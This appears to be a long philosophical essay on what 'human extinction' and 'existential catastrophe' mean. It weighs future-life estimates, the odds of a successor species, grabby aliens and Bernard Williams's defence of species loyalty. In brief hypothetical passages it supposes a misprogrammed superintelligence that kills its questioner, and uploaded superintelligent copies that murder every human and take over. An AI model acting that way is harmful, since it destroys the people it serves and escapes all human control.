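Only the end of all life counts as both extinction and an existential catastrophe on every definition. If humans evolve into a new species or give way to flourishing conscious machines, *Homo sapiens* disappears without an existential catastrophe. Permanent poverty is an existential catastrophe even though *Homo sapiens* survives.

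The unconscious machines can do science and build on one another's work, so they seem to qualify as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. If so, "humanity" survives in a world without human beings or experiences. Bostrom finds this future unacceptable and uses it as an example of flawed realization, because the world is rich and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". His definition gives the verdict most people would expect, but only because of the clause about desirable development. For Greaves, the loss of sentience is enough to make it an extinction.

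These senses are easy to confuse. In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, the class in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. In his example, the machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, and kills the person who asked the question. But the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and from Earth, so the example fits better in his 2013 category of flawed realizations.

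The answers for conscious machines don't depend on how they replace us. Torres uses this to raise the Problem of Bad Extinction, in which engineers upload a religious extremist's mind to a computer and it makes many copies of itself. The copies become superintelligent, murder every human being, settle the galaxy and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has not ended, and on many views of its potential, it has fulfilled it. Bostrom's definition then seems to imply that no existential catastrophe has taken place.

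Greaves's definition has the same problem. If the future could otherwise contain 10^16 human lives, Bostrom's conservative figure, then the eight billion victims are less than a millionth of the total, far below any threshold she would consider. We could reply that "existential catastrophe" means the loss of most of the future's value and was never meant to cover every atrocity. The Holocaust was not an existential catastrophe either, and nobody thinks it any less terrible for that reason. This reply seems right, as long as people don't treat avoiding existential catastrophe as the only thing that matters. Bostrom recommends maximizing the probability of avoiding one only as a rule of thumb, and says there are clearly other moral ends.

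Torres suggests a different repair, which defines an existential catastrophe as one that befalls either the present population or any future population we care about. The murderous machines would then bring about an existential catastrophe, and *Gedanken experimentus* would not. But people care about different populations, so someone who would be proud to have the machines as heirs would disagree with someone who regards them as usurpers about which events qualify. An impartial judge could not use the definition at all, because it makes the meaning of the term depend on whom we care about.

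### Whose lives the largest estimates count

People who argue that preventing extinction should be a priority often cite estimates of enormous numbers of future lives. Most of the lives in the largest estimates would not belong to *Homo sapiens*.

In 2013 Bostrom gave two lower bounds on how much life the accessible universe could hold in the future. If only biological humans live in it, they could have at least 10^34 years of life, or about 10^32 lives of a hundred years each. If most future minds run on computers, the lower bound is 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives.

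The difference comes from how many minds a star can support. For the biological estimate, Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. That is an average of a million people per star at any one time. For the digital estimate, he assumes that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that imitating a human brain takes 10^17. One star could then run 10^25 minds at human speed, and could keep doing so for about five billion years. That makes 10^19 times as many minds for five times as long, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two totals. (Bostrom also expresses the larger total as 10^71 operations, which at his own rate would yield only about 3 × 10^46 years of life. Even that is three trillion times the biological figure.)

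Greaves and MacAskill take their estimates of the number of future lives from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), which counts "human-life-equivalents" rather than members of our species. For comparison, about 10^11 people have lived so far.

| Where civilization spreads | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only (Newberry) | 10^14 | 10^18 |
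| The solar system (Newberry) | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| The Milky Way (Newberry) | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| The accessible universe (Bostrom) | 10^32 | 10^52 |

Bostrom's biological figure for the whole accessible universe is lower than Newberry's for one galaxy because Bostrom assumes far fewer people per star and a much shorter future. It is more useful to compare the two figures within each row, where digital minds multiply the number of lives by at least a thousand, and in Bostrom's case by 10^20.

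Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives is not a reason to preserve *Homo sapiens* for its own sake, because nearly all of those lives depend on the creation of digital minds. If our species lasts as long as it possibly can but never creates a digital mind, the future would contain 10^32 lives on Bostrom's figures, which is 10^20 times fewer. If we instead create happy digital minds that spread through the universe, and our species then dies out, the 10^52 lives can still take place. Someone who simply adds up lives has to prefer the second future.

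The biological estimate doesn't give us such a reason either. We would lose all of those 10^32 lives only if nobody else used the stars we left behind.

The figures give us a strong reason to keep *Homo sapiens* alive for now, because no other beings on Earth can yet create the minds Bostrom counts. That reason would weaken once other beings could carry on without us. On Greaves's definition, a plague that killed every human this year would be an existential catastrophe, but the same plague might not be one in a future where conscious machines outnumbered us and could survive on their own.

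Some people doubt that a computer could be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind suggest it could. A sceptic who was certain that computers could not be conscious should ignore the right-hand column of the table. But such certainty is hard to justify, and a sceptic who allowed a 1% chance that Bostrom's digital future is possible would still expect 10^50 digital lives from it. For his larger figure, Bostrom also assumes that the digital minds would be emulations of human brains. Someone who values human memories and personalities more than human bodies might regard these emulations as a continuation of humanity, and could then use the figure to argue for preserving humanity in that sense, but not for preserving *Homo sapiens*.

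### Agreeing to avoid human extinction

Torres warns that because "human extinction" has several meanings, people who agree to avoid it may disagree about which future would be best. Suppose two such people sign the same petition. One wants there always to be members of *Homo sapiens*. The other accepts Greaves and MacAskill's usage and hopes that happier and more capable digital descendants will replace us within a few centuries. If that happens and the last humans die out, the second signatory will have what they wanted, but the first will have lost everything the petition was meant to protect. A permanent worldwide ban on such successors would delight the first signatory, though the second might consider it an existential catastrophe of the kind Bostrom describes.

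Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" instead of "existential risk" wherever possible, because everyone will understand it. This is good advice when discussing an asteroid that would kill every human and leave no successors. But their simple definition of extinction is the end of "our descendants", and they don't say whether these include machines. The plainer term has the same ambiguity, which is harder to notice because the words are familiar.

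The two signatories can avoid most of the confusion by saying which outcomes in the table they want to prevent. Both presumably oppose the end of all life, and they would probably agree about permanent poverty and unconscious machines as well. They disagree about conscious machines and perhaps about a new species. A good definition can help them identify that disagreement but can't resolve it. Greaves says that it matters most to be clear about which definition one is using, and that there is plenty of room for reasonable people to prefer different ones.

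The word "desirable" in Bostrom's definition leaves this open too. The first signatory can accept the definition in full and still argue that conscious machines, however happy, would be a flawed realization of humanity's potential. Bostrom offers some support for this argument by quoting the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that includes the search for knowledge, the growth of artistic traditions and the hope for a more just society. Adams thinks the connection between humanity's future and its past matters, in addition to how good people's lives are at any given time. He also thinks that beings from another planet who understood the project would owe it respect, so he is not appealing only to our loyalty to our own kind.

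On Adams's view, our replacement by happy machines that knew nothing of our history would be a much greater loss than the total view implies. But if the machines continued our science and our debates about justice, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* might be no loss at all. To say that this second future would also be worse, the first signatory needs a reason that applies even when our successors are happy and accomplished and continue everything we began.

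## Another intelligent species after us, on Earth or from elsewhere

A species that evolved millions of years after our extinction could continue our science or our arguments about justice only by digging up whatever remained of them. So anyone who thinks such a species would make our extinction less bad must be thinking mainly of the value of its own lives and achievements.

Unlike an asteroid impact that killed everything on Earth, including microbes, a pandemic that killed every human but harmed no other species would leave apes, crows and octopuses alive. One of their lineages might then produce a species like ours over the next billion years or so.

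In his 2013 paper, Bostrom grants that a new intelligent species might evolve to take our place, but thinks this "very far from certain", and less likely if the catastrophe also kills the great apes. The new species also might not have the qualities we have reason to value. He would therefore still count a pandemic that killed all humans as an existential catastrophe.

This fits awkwardly with his definition. The new species would have evolved on Earth, so it would be Earth-originating intelligent life, which is what Bostrom means by "humanity". He must think that such life can end and then begin again, much as a restaurant has closed for good even if another one later opens in the same building. That is a sensible use of the word "end", but the definition then depends on whether there is a gap. If conscious machines replace us next year, Earth-originating intelligent life has not ended.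 If equally happy descendants of chimpanzees replace us in ten million years, it has, although the two futures may be almost equally good. So we can't tell how much the pandemic destroys from the fact that Bostrom calls it an existential catastrophe. (On Greaves's definition, which depends on expected value, it would count as one only if a good successor were unlikely enough.)

### What a successor species would make up for

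Let V be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, p the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth after the pandemic, and q the value of that species' future as a fraction of V. The future after the pandemic is then worth pqV, so the two catastrophes lose:

- the pandemic: V(1 − pq)
- sterilization: V

This leaves out the deaths of the humans and animals alive at the time, and assumes that nobody arrives from elsewhere.

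| Chance of a successor (p) | Value of its future relative to ours (q) | Loss from the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.10V |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75V |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99V |
| 90% | 1.2 | −0.08V (a gain) |
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.25V |

With a 90% chance of an equally good successor, sterilization is ten times as bad as the pandemic. If V is 10^16 lives, Bostrom's conservative figure, the expected loss from the pandemic is still 10^15 lives, or about 125,000 for each person it kills. With only a 1% chance of such a successor, the two catastrophes are almost equally bad.

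In the last row, the successors' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so a sterile planet would be better. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises a milder version of this worry, arguing that if humans died out, a civilization of other animals might colonize space with worse results than if humans had done so. That is possible, but we know so little about these creatures that it's hard to see why we should expect them to do worse than us rather than better. Bostrom's condition also doesn't require them to resemble us. A species with no interest in music or romance might have other qualities that we would have reason to value if we could understand them.

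Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, makes an earlier version of this comparison, using chances of survival instead of amounts of value. He argues that human extinction would be preferable only if the chance that a new intelligent species evolves, multiplied by the chance that it then avoids extinction, is greater than the chance that humans avoid extinction. If humans have a 20% chance of avoiding extinction and a new species has a 10% chance of evolving, human extinction would not be preferable even if the new species were certain to survive. Humans have the great advantage of already existing, and Tonn concludes that they are "earth-life's best bet".

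### Why a long delay costs little

A successor might take ten million years to evolve. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, that delay uses up 1% of the time and reduces q from 1 to 0.99. If p is 60%, the loss from the delay is 0.006V. Reducing p from 60% to 50% would lose 0.1V, about 17 times as much.

Bostrom made a similar comparison for space settlement in 2003. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying settlement by more than ten million years. The resources of space will last for billions of years, so whether anyone ever uses them matters much more than when they start. His calculation assumes that we don't discount later welfare.

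A much longer delay would matter more, because a species that evolved 500 million years from now would have only half as much time left on Earth as we do. This would matter less if the species could move elsewhere.

### The hard steps before intelligence

The case for a low p begins with a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are very different processes, so we would expect intelligence typically to take either far less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable, or far more. If it took far less, we would probably find ourselves on a much younger Earth, so Carter concluded that it takes far more. Most planets then become uninhabitable before intelligence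 evolves. Observers can only find themselves on the rare planets where it evolved unusually fast, and even there it will usually have appeared rather late in the planet's habitable period.

Carter thought that evolution had to pass through a few *hard steps*. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. Suppose there are four such steps, each takes 100 billion years on average, and a planet has five billion years. The chance that all four happen in the right order is about (5/100)^4 ÷ 24, or one in four million. On the planets where they do, the steps tend to be about a billion years apart, with another billion years left at the end, much like in Earth's history. The spacing would be the same if each step took 100 trillion years on average, so we can't tell from the dates how hard the steps are.

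Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) put Carter's argument in Bayesian terms in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), of sexual reproduction and of intelligence. For each transition's average waiting time, they initially treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years. This gave an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has a greater than 1% chance of producing intelligence. After they revised their estimates using dates from the fossil record, that probability fell to 0.03%.

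The result depends heavily on the upper limit set for the average waits. The dates are strong evidence against very short average waits but can't rule out very long ones, because anyone who studies them must live on a planet where every step happened. In a version with three transitions, the team would have had to lower the limit to about 40 billion years, which they consider unrealistic, to get even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence exceeds one in ten. They acknowledge that their conclusion would not hold under the *self-indication assumption*, on which our existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. They leave open whether this assumption is correct, but point out that it would also favour bizarre theories that posit enough observers.

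These odds are for a planet that starts without life. After the pandemic, Earth would still have eukaryotes, sex and animals with large brains, and only intelligence would have to evolve again. If we treat this as a single step with a constant chance of happening each year, p depends only on how long it takes on average:

| Average wait for intelligence, starting from today's animals | Chance that it evolves within a billion years (p) | Loss from the pandemic if q = 1 |
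|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | over 99.9% | almost nothing |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 0.37V |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 0.90V |
| 1 trillion years | 0.1% | 0.999V |

Someone who thinks every order of magnitude from 100 million years to 10^10 billion years is equally likely should put p at about 11%. If the range stops at a trillion years, p rises to 31%. So Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors could be right that intelligent life is extraordinarily rare in the universe, and it could still have a reasonable chance of evolving again on Earth.

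### Were the steps hard at all?

The most thorough challenge to Carter comes from Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and his colleagues reply that low oxygen is an obvious reason to geologists. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere reached these levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have existed for the first 91% of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves.

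They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were really improbable. Some may have happened several times, in lineages that died out and left no recognizable fossils. Others may have happened only once because the first species to succeed prevented others from following. Humans may have done this by taking over the niche for intelligent animals and driving competitors such as the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers still debate whether we did.

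If humans prevent other species from becoming intelligent, our extinction would remove that obstacle. The atmosphere also already contains oxygen, so a successor wouldn't have to wait for it to build up. But the competitors that came closest to our intelligence are extinct, and the remaining animals would have to evolve much further.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved it. Snyder-Beattie's team had already tried a version in which land vertebrates and then intelligence could evolve only once there was enough oxygen. This made short waiting times more likely, but over 60% of the probability still fell on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance. Oxygen can therefore explain why we didn't appear earlier without explaining why we appeared at all. Finding that one of the transitions had a second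 independent origin would be much better evidence, since both teams agree it would count strongly against that transition being improbable.

### Apes, elephants and horseshoe crabs

Many people expect another species to replace us because they think evolution tends to produce intelligence. In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) calls this the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which apes learn to talk and farm following a nuclear war. Lineweaver asked Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence, for the best evidence of such a trend. Drake pointed to the steady growth of brains in the fossil record.

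Lineweaver replies that we would find a similar trend for any feature if we began with the species in which it is most extreme. Elephants have very long noses, and their ancestors' noses get shorter the further back we look, but nobody concludes that evolution tends to produce trunks. In most lineages that separated from ours, brains have stayed about the same size relative to bodies. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar point against the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought it was generally "better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr said that only one of more than 28 major groups of animals, the one that includes vertebrates, had produced intelligence, with the possible exception of octopuses and their relatives.

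Dolphins and birds evolved larger brains separately from us. Lineweaver thinks this is weak evidence about aliens, because dolphins, birds and humans inherited the same genetic machinery from billions of years of shared ancestry. But any animal that might succeed us on Earth has inherited that machinery too, so this part of his argument makes another intelligent species here somewhat more likely.

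*The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) defends the opposite view, that general intelligence is not a fluke even if *Homo sapiens* may be one. It argues that an observer 65 million years ago would have thought certain predatory dinosaurs more likely than the tiny mammals of the time to become the first technological species. This is a good reason not to be too confident about which animals could succeed us. However, dinosaurs had about 150 million years and, as far as anyone knows, none became a technological species, which is some evidence against the paper's view.

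Bostrom is surely right that p is higher if the great apes survive. Evolution sometimes repeats itself when a species' close relatives live on. A Big Think article based on an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the flightless rail of Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean. The bird died out, but its flying parent species survived, and a flightless form evolved again. The rail is probably too hopeful a comparison, though, because our own parent species is long gone. Chimpanzees have had exactly as much time as we have since our lineages separated, and they have not developed anything like human technology.

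Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence helps a species to survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs, which lack it, have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Mass extinctions have not favoured clever animals. Klotz also argues that intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that uses it.

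The comparison with horseshoe crabs is a little unfair, because they are a group of species and we are one. Klotz's argument is also more about how long intelligence lasts than how often it evolves. If intelligence tends to destroy the species that have it, both our future and a successor's would be shorter, so V would be smaller, but q might not change.

Nothing here justifies a precise value for p, but 30% seems defensible. With that value and q equal to 1, the pandemic would cause 70% of the loss that sterilization would. Much of the value we might hope to recover would depend on an event that has happened at most once.

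### Aliens who would exist anyway

Suppose that we and ten civilizations in distant galaxies each have a future worth V, and that none of them will ever hear of us. Our extinction reduces the total from 11V to 10V, which is a drop of only about 9%, but the loss is still V, the same as if we were alone.

Greaves measures a catastrophe by the amount of value lost, not the proportion. A fire that kills a family in Norway is just as bad whether or not there are happy families in Peru.

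The same reasoning gives a different answer if aliens would use planets and stars that we would otherwise have used. Some of their people would then exist only because we had gone extinct, and an impartial judge should subtract the value of those lives from the loss, just as with a new species on Earth. (Aliens who arrived while we were still here, and wanted to rule or remove us, would raise other questions.)

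### Aliens who would settle the space we left empty

Hanson, Martin and colleagues give the best-known model of such aliens in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and lasts unless another grabby civilization displaces it. They use these aliens to explain why we exist so early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, and if intelligence requires several hard steps, long-lived planets have a much better chance of producing it. On most of their assumptions, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Their explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline because new civilizations like ours can't arise in territory already taken.

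The model needs only three numbers:

- *The number of hard steps.* Hanson's team use Earth's history to estimate how quickly the chance of a new civilization rises with time, and take six as their middle figure for the resulting power law.
- *The rate at which grabby civilizations appear.* They estimate this by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin.
- *The speed of expansion.* We see no alien territory in the sky, and they conclude that the frontiers must move at a large fraction of the speed of light. An observer then has little time between first seeing a frontier and being overrun by it.

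From these numbers, they estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

If so, the space we left empty would not stay empty. Let a be the share of our future resources that aliens would take over, and b the value they would create with those resources relative to what we would have created. If any successor on Earth claimed the same space that we would have claimed, the losses become:

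- the pandemic: V[1 − pq − (1 − p)ab]
- sterilization: V(1 − ab)

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* puts a at 84% or more. The estimate assumes that our choices also settle what exact copies of us elsewhere do, which many people will reject. If a is 84%, aliens would use the resources as well as we would, and an equally good successor has a 10% chance of evolving on Earth, then the expected loss is 0.16V from sterilization and 0.144V from the pandemic. Without the aliens, the losses would be V and 0.9V. The aliens make both catastrophes much less bad, and they also shrink the difference between them from 0.1V to 0.016V, because they would use most of the resources whether or not the apes survived.

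Delays also matter more when there are neighbours. Suppose a civilization starting from Earth today would meet its neighbours in a billion years, with both frontiers moving at nearly the speed of light, and ignore the expansion of the universe. A successor that starts ten million years later loses about 1.5% of the space, and one that starts 400 million years later loses almost half. If the meeting were only 200 million years away, the later successor would get nothing, because the neighbours would already have reached Earth. The lost space would still be inhabited, though, so how much value is lost depends on b.

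The model's conclusions depend on its assumptions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expanding civilizations would be visible. Astronomers have searched for galaxies that give off the waste heat of enormous industries and found no obvious cases, but machines that expanded quietly could have gone unnoticed. Hanson and colleagues also allow for something like this, and say that the aliens might then be expanding more slowly. If Mills and his co-authors are right that there were no hard steps, our early arrival is much less puzzling, and this argument for grabby aliens is much weaker. Snyder-Beattie's calculation assumes hard steps but makes neighbours unlikely. With four transitions, it gives a probability of about 89% that intelligent life has less than a one in 10^24 chance of arising on a given planet, which would probably leave us alone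 in the observable universe. In that case a is 0, and nobody else will use what we leave behind.

The chances of alien neighbours and of a successor on Earth are also linked, because both depend on which steps were hard. If the hard step was the origin of life, aliens are rare, but Earth has already passed that step and a successor here may be quite likely. If it was human-like intelligence, both are unlikely, and the pandemic would destroy nearly as much as the asteroid. If neither step was hard, we should expect both aliens and a successor on Earth, and would have to explain why no aliens have arrived yet.

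## Williams's benevolent aliens and loyalty to the human species

At the end of *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines aliens who arrive while we are still here and think the world would be better off without us. Their case differs from that of aliens who settle the space we left empty after going extinct, who would take nothing from anyone. Most of the essay is about animals. It argues against the charge, made by Peter Singer and other philosophers, that favouring humans is speciesism and no better than racism or sexism. Williams defends favouring humans, and he uses the aliens to show what giving it up could commit us to.

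### The visitors

Science fiction usually makes it easy to choose whether to fight aliens, because the hostile ones are slimy or metallic and want to kill us, while the friendly ones are furry and want to help. Williams is more interested in visitors who fit neither pattern.

Williams begins with aliens who are kind but revolting. Their apparent faces seethe with what seem to be worms, and they want to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher might point out that their kindness is morally significant but their looks are not. Williams then supposes that we can never get used to them, and that they gently aim to make the world more disgusting by our standards. Humans might hardly be able to bear living in that world, even though the aliens would harm nobody.

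The aliens in Williams's next case are managers who are fairly good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and who have had far more success than we have in running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much pride in one's species, or too much cultural independence, leads to trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, where necessary, of some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters rallying under the banner "Defend humanity". Every human would survive the reforms and might well be happier, so on the total view there is a good case for collaborating.

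Finally, Williams imagines equally fair-minded aliens who know our history well and conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that things in this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He does not claim that well-informed aliens would think this, or that humans who believe in universal moral principles would have to agree. But such humans might agree, and if they were reluctant, he doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance was not just another self-serving prejudice. The only question left, he says, seems to be: "Which side are you on?"

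### The argument behind the question

Williams doesn't answer his question directly, but he leaves little doubt about his own side. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. There is no cosmic point of view, so nothing is important absolutely. Things are only ever important to someone.
2. Human beings are important to human beings. We can favour them without believing that they are more important than other creatures, period.
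3. "She's a human being" can therefore be a reason for action with no further reason behind it. It expresses loyalty to our species, which is a coherent ethical idea that we already use.
4. Critics who want to replace this loyalty with something impartial either appeal to things that also matter only to us, or bring the cosmic point of view back in disguise.
5. So we may side with humanity against the aliens without first showing that the universe is better with us in it.

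He never states the conclusion in these words, but his closing question invites it.

### Important to whom?

Many people have believed that humans have a definite rank in the scheme of things. Petrarch and other Renaissance writers thought the rank was high. Luther thought humans were wretchedly fallen, but that their fall was of the greatest importance to God. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell made the same assumption when he dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are, because that is depressing only if there is a scale on which we score badly. Williams prefers Nietzsche's fable about clever creatures on a distant planet who invented knowledge and then died out, after which it was as though nothing had happened.

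It doesn't follow that our extinction is unimportant. It can be extremely important to us now, and to anyone else who cares about us.

Singer would give special protection to *persons*, meaning beings of any species who are self-aware and see themselves as existing over time. Williams asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. If it is relevant because we value it, we also value being human. If it is relevant because a world with self-aware beings in it is better, he thinks this assumes that the universe favors the qualities we happen to have. The variety of insects is at least as spectacular as human culture, but nobody concludes from this that insects should come first.

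But impartiality doesn't require belief in a cosmic point of view. A referee can be impartial just by ignoring the fact that she supports one of the teams. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people who take the side of non-humans also do so from a human point of view. We can't take any other, but this doesn't settle what we should conclude from the one we have. Sidgwick's talk of the universe's point of view can be read as a figure of speech for judging without regard to one's own position.

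Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but concedes much of this. If someone simply values sentience and rationality and doesn't value humanity as such, Williams can say only that their values have no firmer foundation than his own. That makes the argument a draw, because neither favouring humans nor refusing to favour them requires a belief in cosmic importance.

Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who supports human enhancement, argues against Williams that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whatever we happen to care about. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that for Williams a person's motivations include loyalties and patterns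 of emotion as well as desires, and that reflection and imagination can change them, so an indifferent parent may still be able to reason their way to caring. Perhaps not every indifferent parent could. Grau's stronger reply is that even if some reasons hold whatever we care about, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a race

Williams distinguishes favouring humans from racism. Few racists have thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or character, which would at least have been the right sort of reason if they had been true. People who favour humans generally don't make such claims. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like.

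He adds that a man who thinks the only question about women is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With animals, how we should treat them is the only question, because they can't argue back. Intelligent aliens could, and they might be loyal to their own species. We would then have to spell out an idea we have always been able to take for granted.

Savulescu replies that racists could just as easily have treated race as a basic reason, and that they usually didn't only by historical accident. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, suggest that the two cases look different because the victims of racism could demand a justification, while no creature outside our species has ever been able to ask us for one. This explanation seems right, and racism would be no less wrong if racists gave no reasons for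 it instead of bad ones.

Williams himself says that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. He compares species loyalty to the loyalty of Basque separatists, and admits that such attachments often come with lies and violence, though they can also give a life a rich and particular character. Showing that loyalty to our species is coherent is not enough, because loyalty to a race is coherent too. We also need to know which loyalties are acceptable.

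In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) compares belonging to the same species with other relations that might give people special reasons. Being someone's parent clearly does, belonging to the animal kingdom clearly doesn't, and most liberals think belonging to the same race is a pernicious basis for loyalty. He thinks belonging to the same species is most like belonging to the same race, because both are purely biological. It differs from sharing a culture, since some humans with very severe cognitive impairments cannot share our values. He also doubts that species loyalty does good overall. It may lead us to take better care of those humans, but it also makes us treat animals' interests as insignificant, and far more animals suffer from this than humans benefit.

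Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species membership doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter to us, because we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human. He argues that our loyalty is to human beings in the everyday sense of the kind of creature we are, an idea much older than genetics.

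This makes the loyalty easier to defend, but it is no longer loyalty to *Homo sapiens*. If our silicon neighbours are human because they have always shared our lives, a loyal human could welcome some successors from another biological species. Strangers who had just landed would have a much weaker claim to that loyalty, however admirable they were. Loyalty might also extend beyond humanity to "planetism", or partiality to creatures from one's own planet. Pugh and colleagues mention that the philosopher John Cottingham considered this idea, though he seems to have doubted that human welfare depends on it. A planetist might regret the loss of intelligent life from Earth more than the loss of our species.

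Savulescu changes the burning building case so that the people inside are permanently unconscious, and most of us then feel much less urgency. He concludes that we cared about them as persons all along. Grau replies that concern for persons can't explain why we don't eat our dead, an example he takes from the philosopher Cora Diamond. McMahan has admitted that his view makes it hard to justify treating dead humans and dead animals differently, but he asks whether this should make us doubt the view or the practice. Both kinds of concern may be real, with concern for persons explaining most of our response to emergencies.

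### Loyalty with a reason behind it

Pugh and colleagues reject Williams's version of species loyalty and offer their own. They borrow from Thomas Hurka's defence of favouring one's fellow citizens, which holds that a shared history can justify loyalty if it has produced good things. Two former SS soldiers share a history, but it was evil, so it gives them no reason to favour each other. Humans share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and that history has produced science, the arts and a great deal of welfare. It has also produced terrible evils, but Pugh and colleagues think the good outweighs them.

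On this view, if we can rescue either a human or a benevolent alien from a burning building, we may choose the human. More surprisingly, we may also, at least up to a point, save humanity over an alien civilization that is objectively more valuable. This is a considerable concession from a team that includes one of Williams's sternest critics.

It also lets them say, as Williams can't, that the aliens' future would be better and that we may still choose our own. Suppose an impartial judge values humanity's future at 100 and the aliens' at 120. Someone whose loyalty permits them to give human welfare one and a half times its usual weight can count our future as 150 and side with the resisters. If the aliens' future is worth 200, this person must let the aliens' future prevail. The extra weight affects only what the person may do, and the impartial value of our future remains 100.

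Nobody has given a good argument for any particular weight. Pugh and colleagues cite McMahan's view that species partiality could justify doing at most "marginally more" for our own kind. If so, the weight is close to 1, and loyalty could justify resistance only when the aliens' future was slightly better than ours.

### An observer who feels all the suffering in the world

Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all suffering and cares about it equally. Williams asks what it would be like to be this observer and feel the pain of every creature on Earth as vividly as our own. He thinks even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that if we let it guide our actions, we would annihilate the planet and any other planet with similar suffering. He says our inability to care equally about everything is "a condition of our existence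 and our sanity", not a bias we should correct.

Singer and Savulescu reply that Williams has described an observer who notices only suffering. An observer who also took account of happiness would destroy the planet only if the suffering outweighed the happiness, and Singer has never believed that suffering is all that counts. Grau thinks the argument survives this reply, because anyone in such torment would find the world's pleasures little consolation. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to make humanity happy if it meant torturing one child to death. Grau acknowledges that refusing to create such a world is different from destroying one that already exists.

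The argument still doesn't seem to establish its conclusion. No human could bear to feel all the world's suffering, but this reflects the limits of human minds. An impartial judge has to compare welfare, which doesn't require experiencing it. Similarly, a doctor can work out which patient needs help most urgently without feeling her patients' pain, and she would be useless in an emergency if she felt all of it.

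The nightmare also wouldn't lead to the aliens' conclusion. Their own planets presumably contain suffering too, so the tormented observer would destroy those as well. An observer could conclude that the universe would be better with the aliens and without us only by weighing good against bad, as Singer says the observer should.

Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that Singer and McMahan misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it to his wider criticisms of moral theory. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, defends Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why views like Williams's seem misguided to supporters of enhancement. Grau sees a clash between two sensibilities. Williams thought there was something crazy about the idea that we should protect wild animals from one another, and he distrusted any theory that recommended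 it. McMahan followed the same thought and concluded that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out. Williams's argument starts from what a sane person could bear to think, so it will mainly persuade people who already share his distrust of theory.

### What the aliens would owe us

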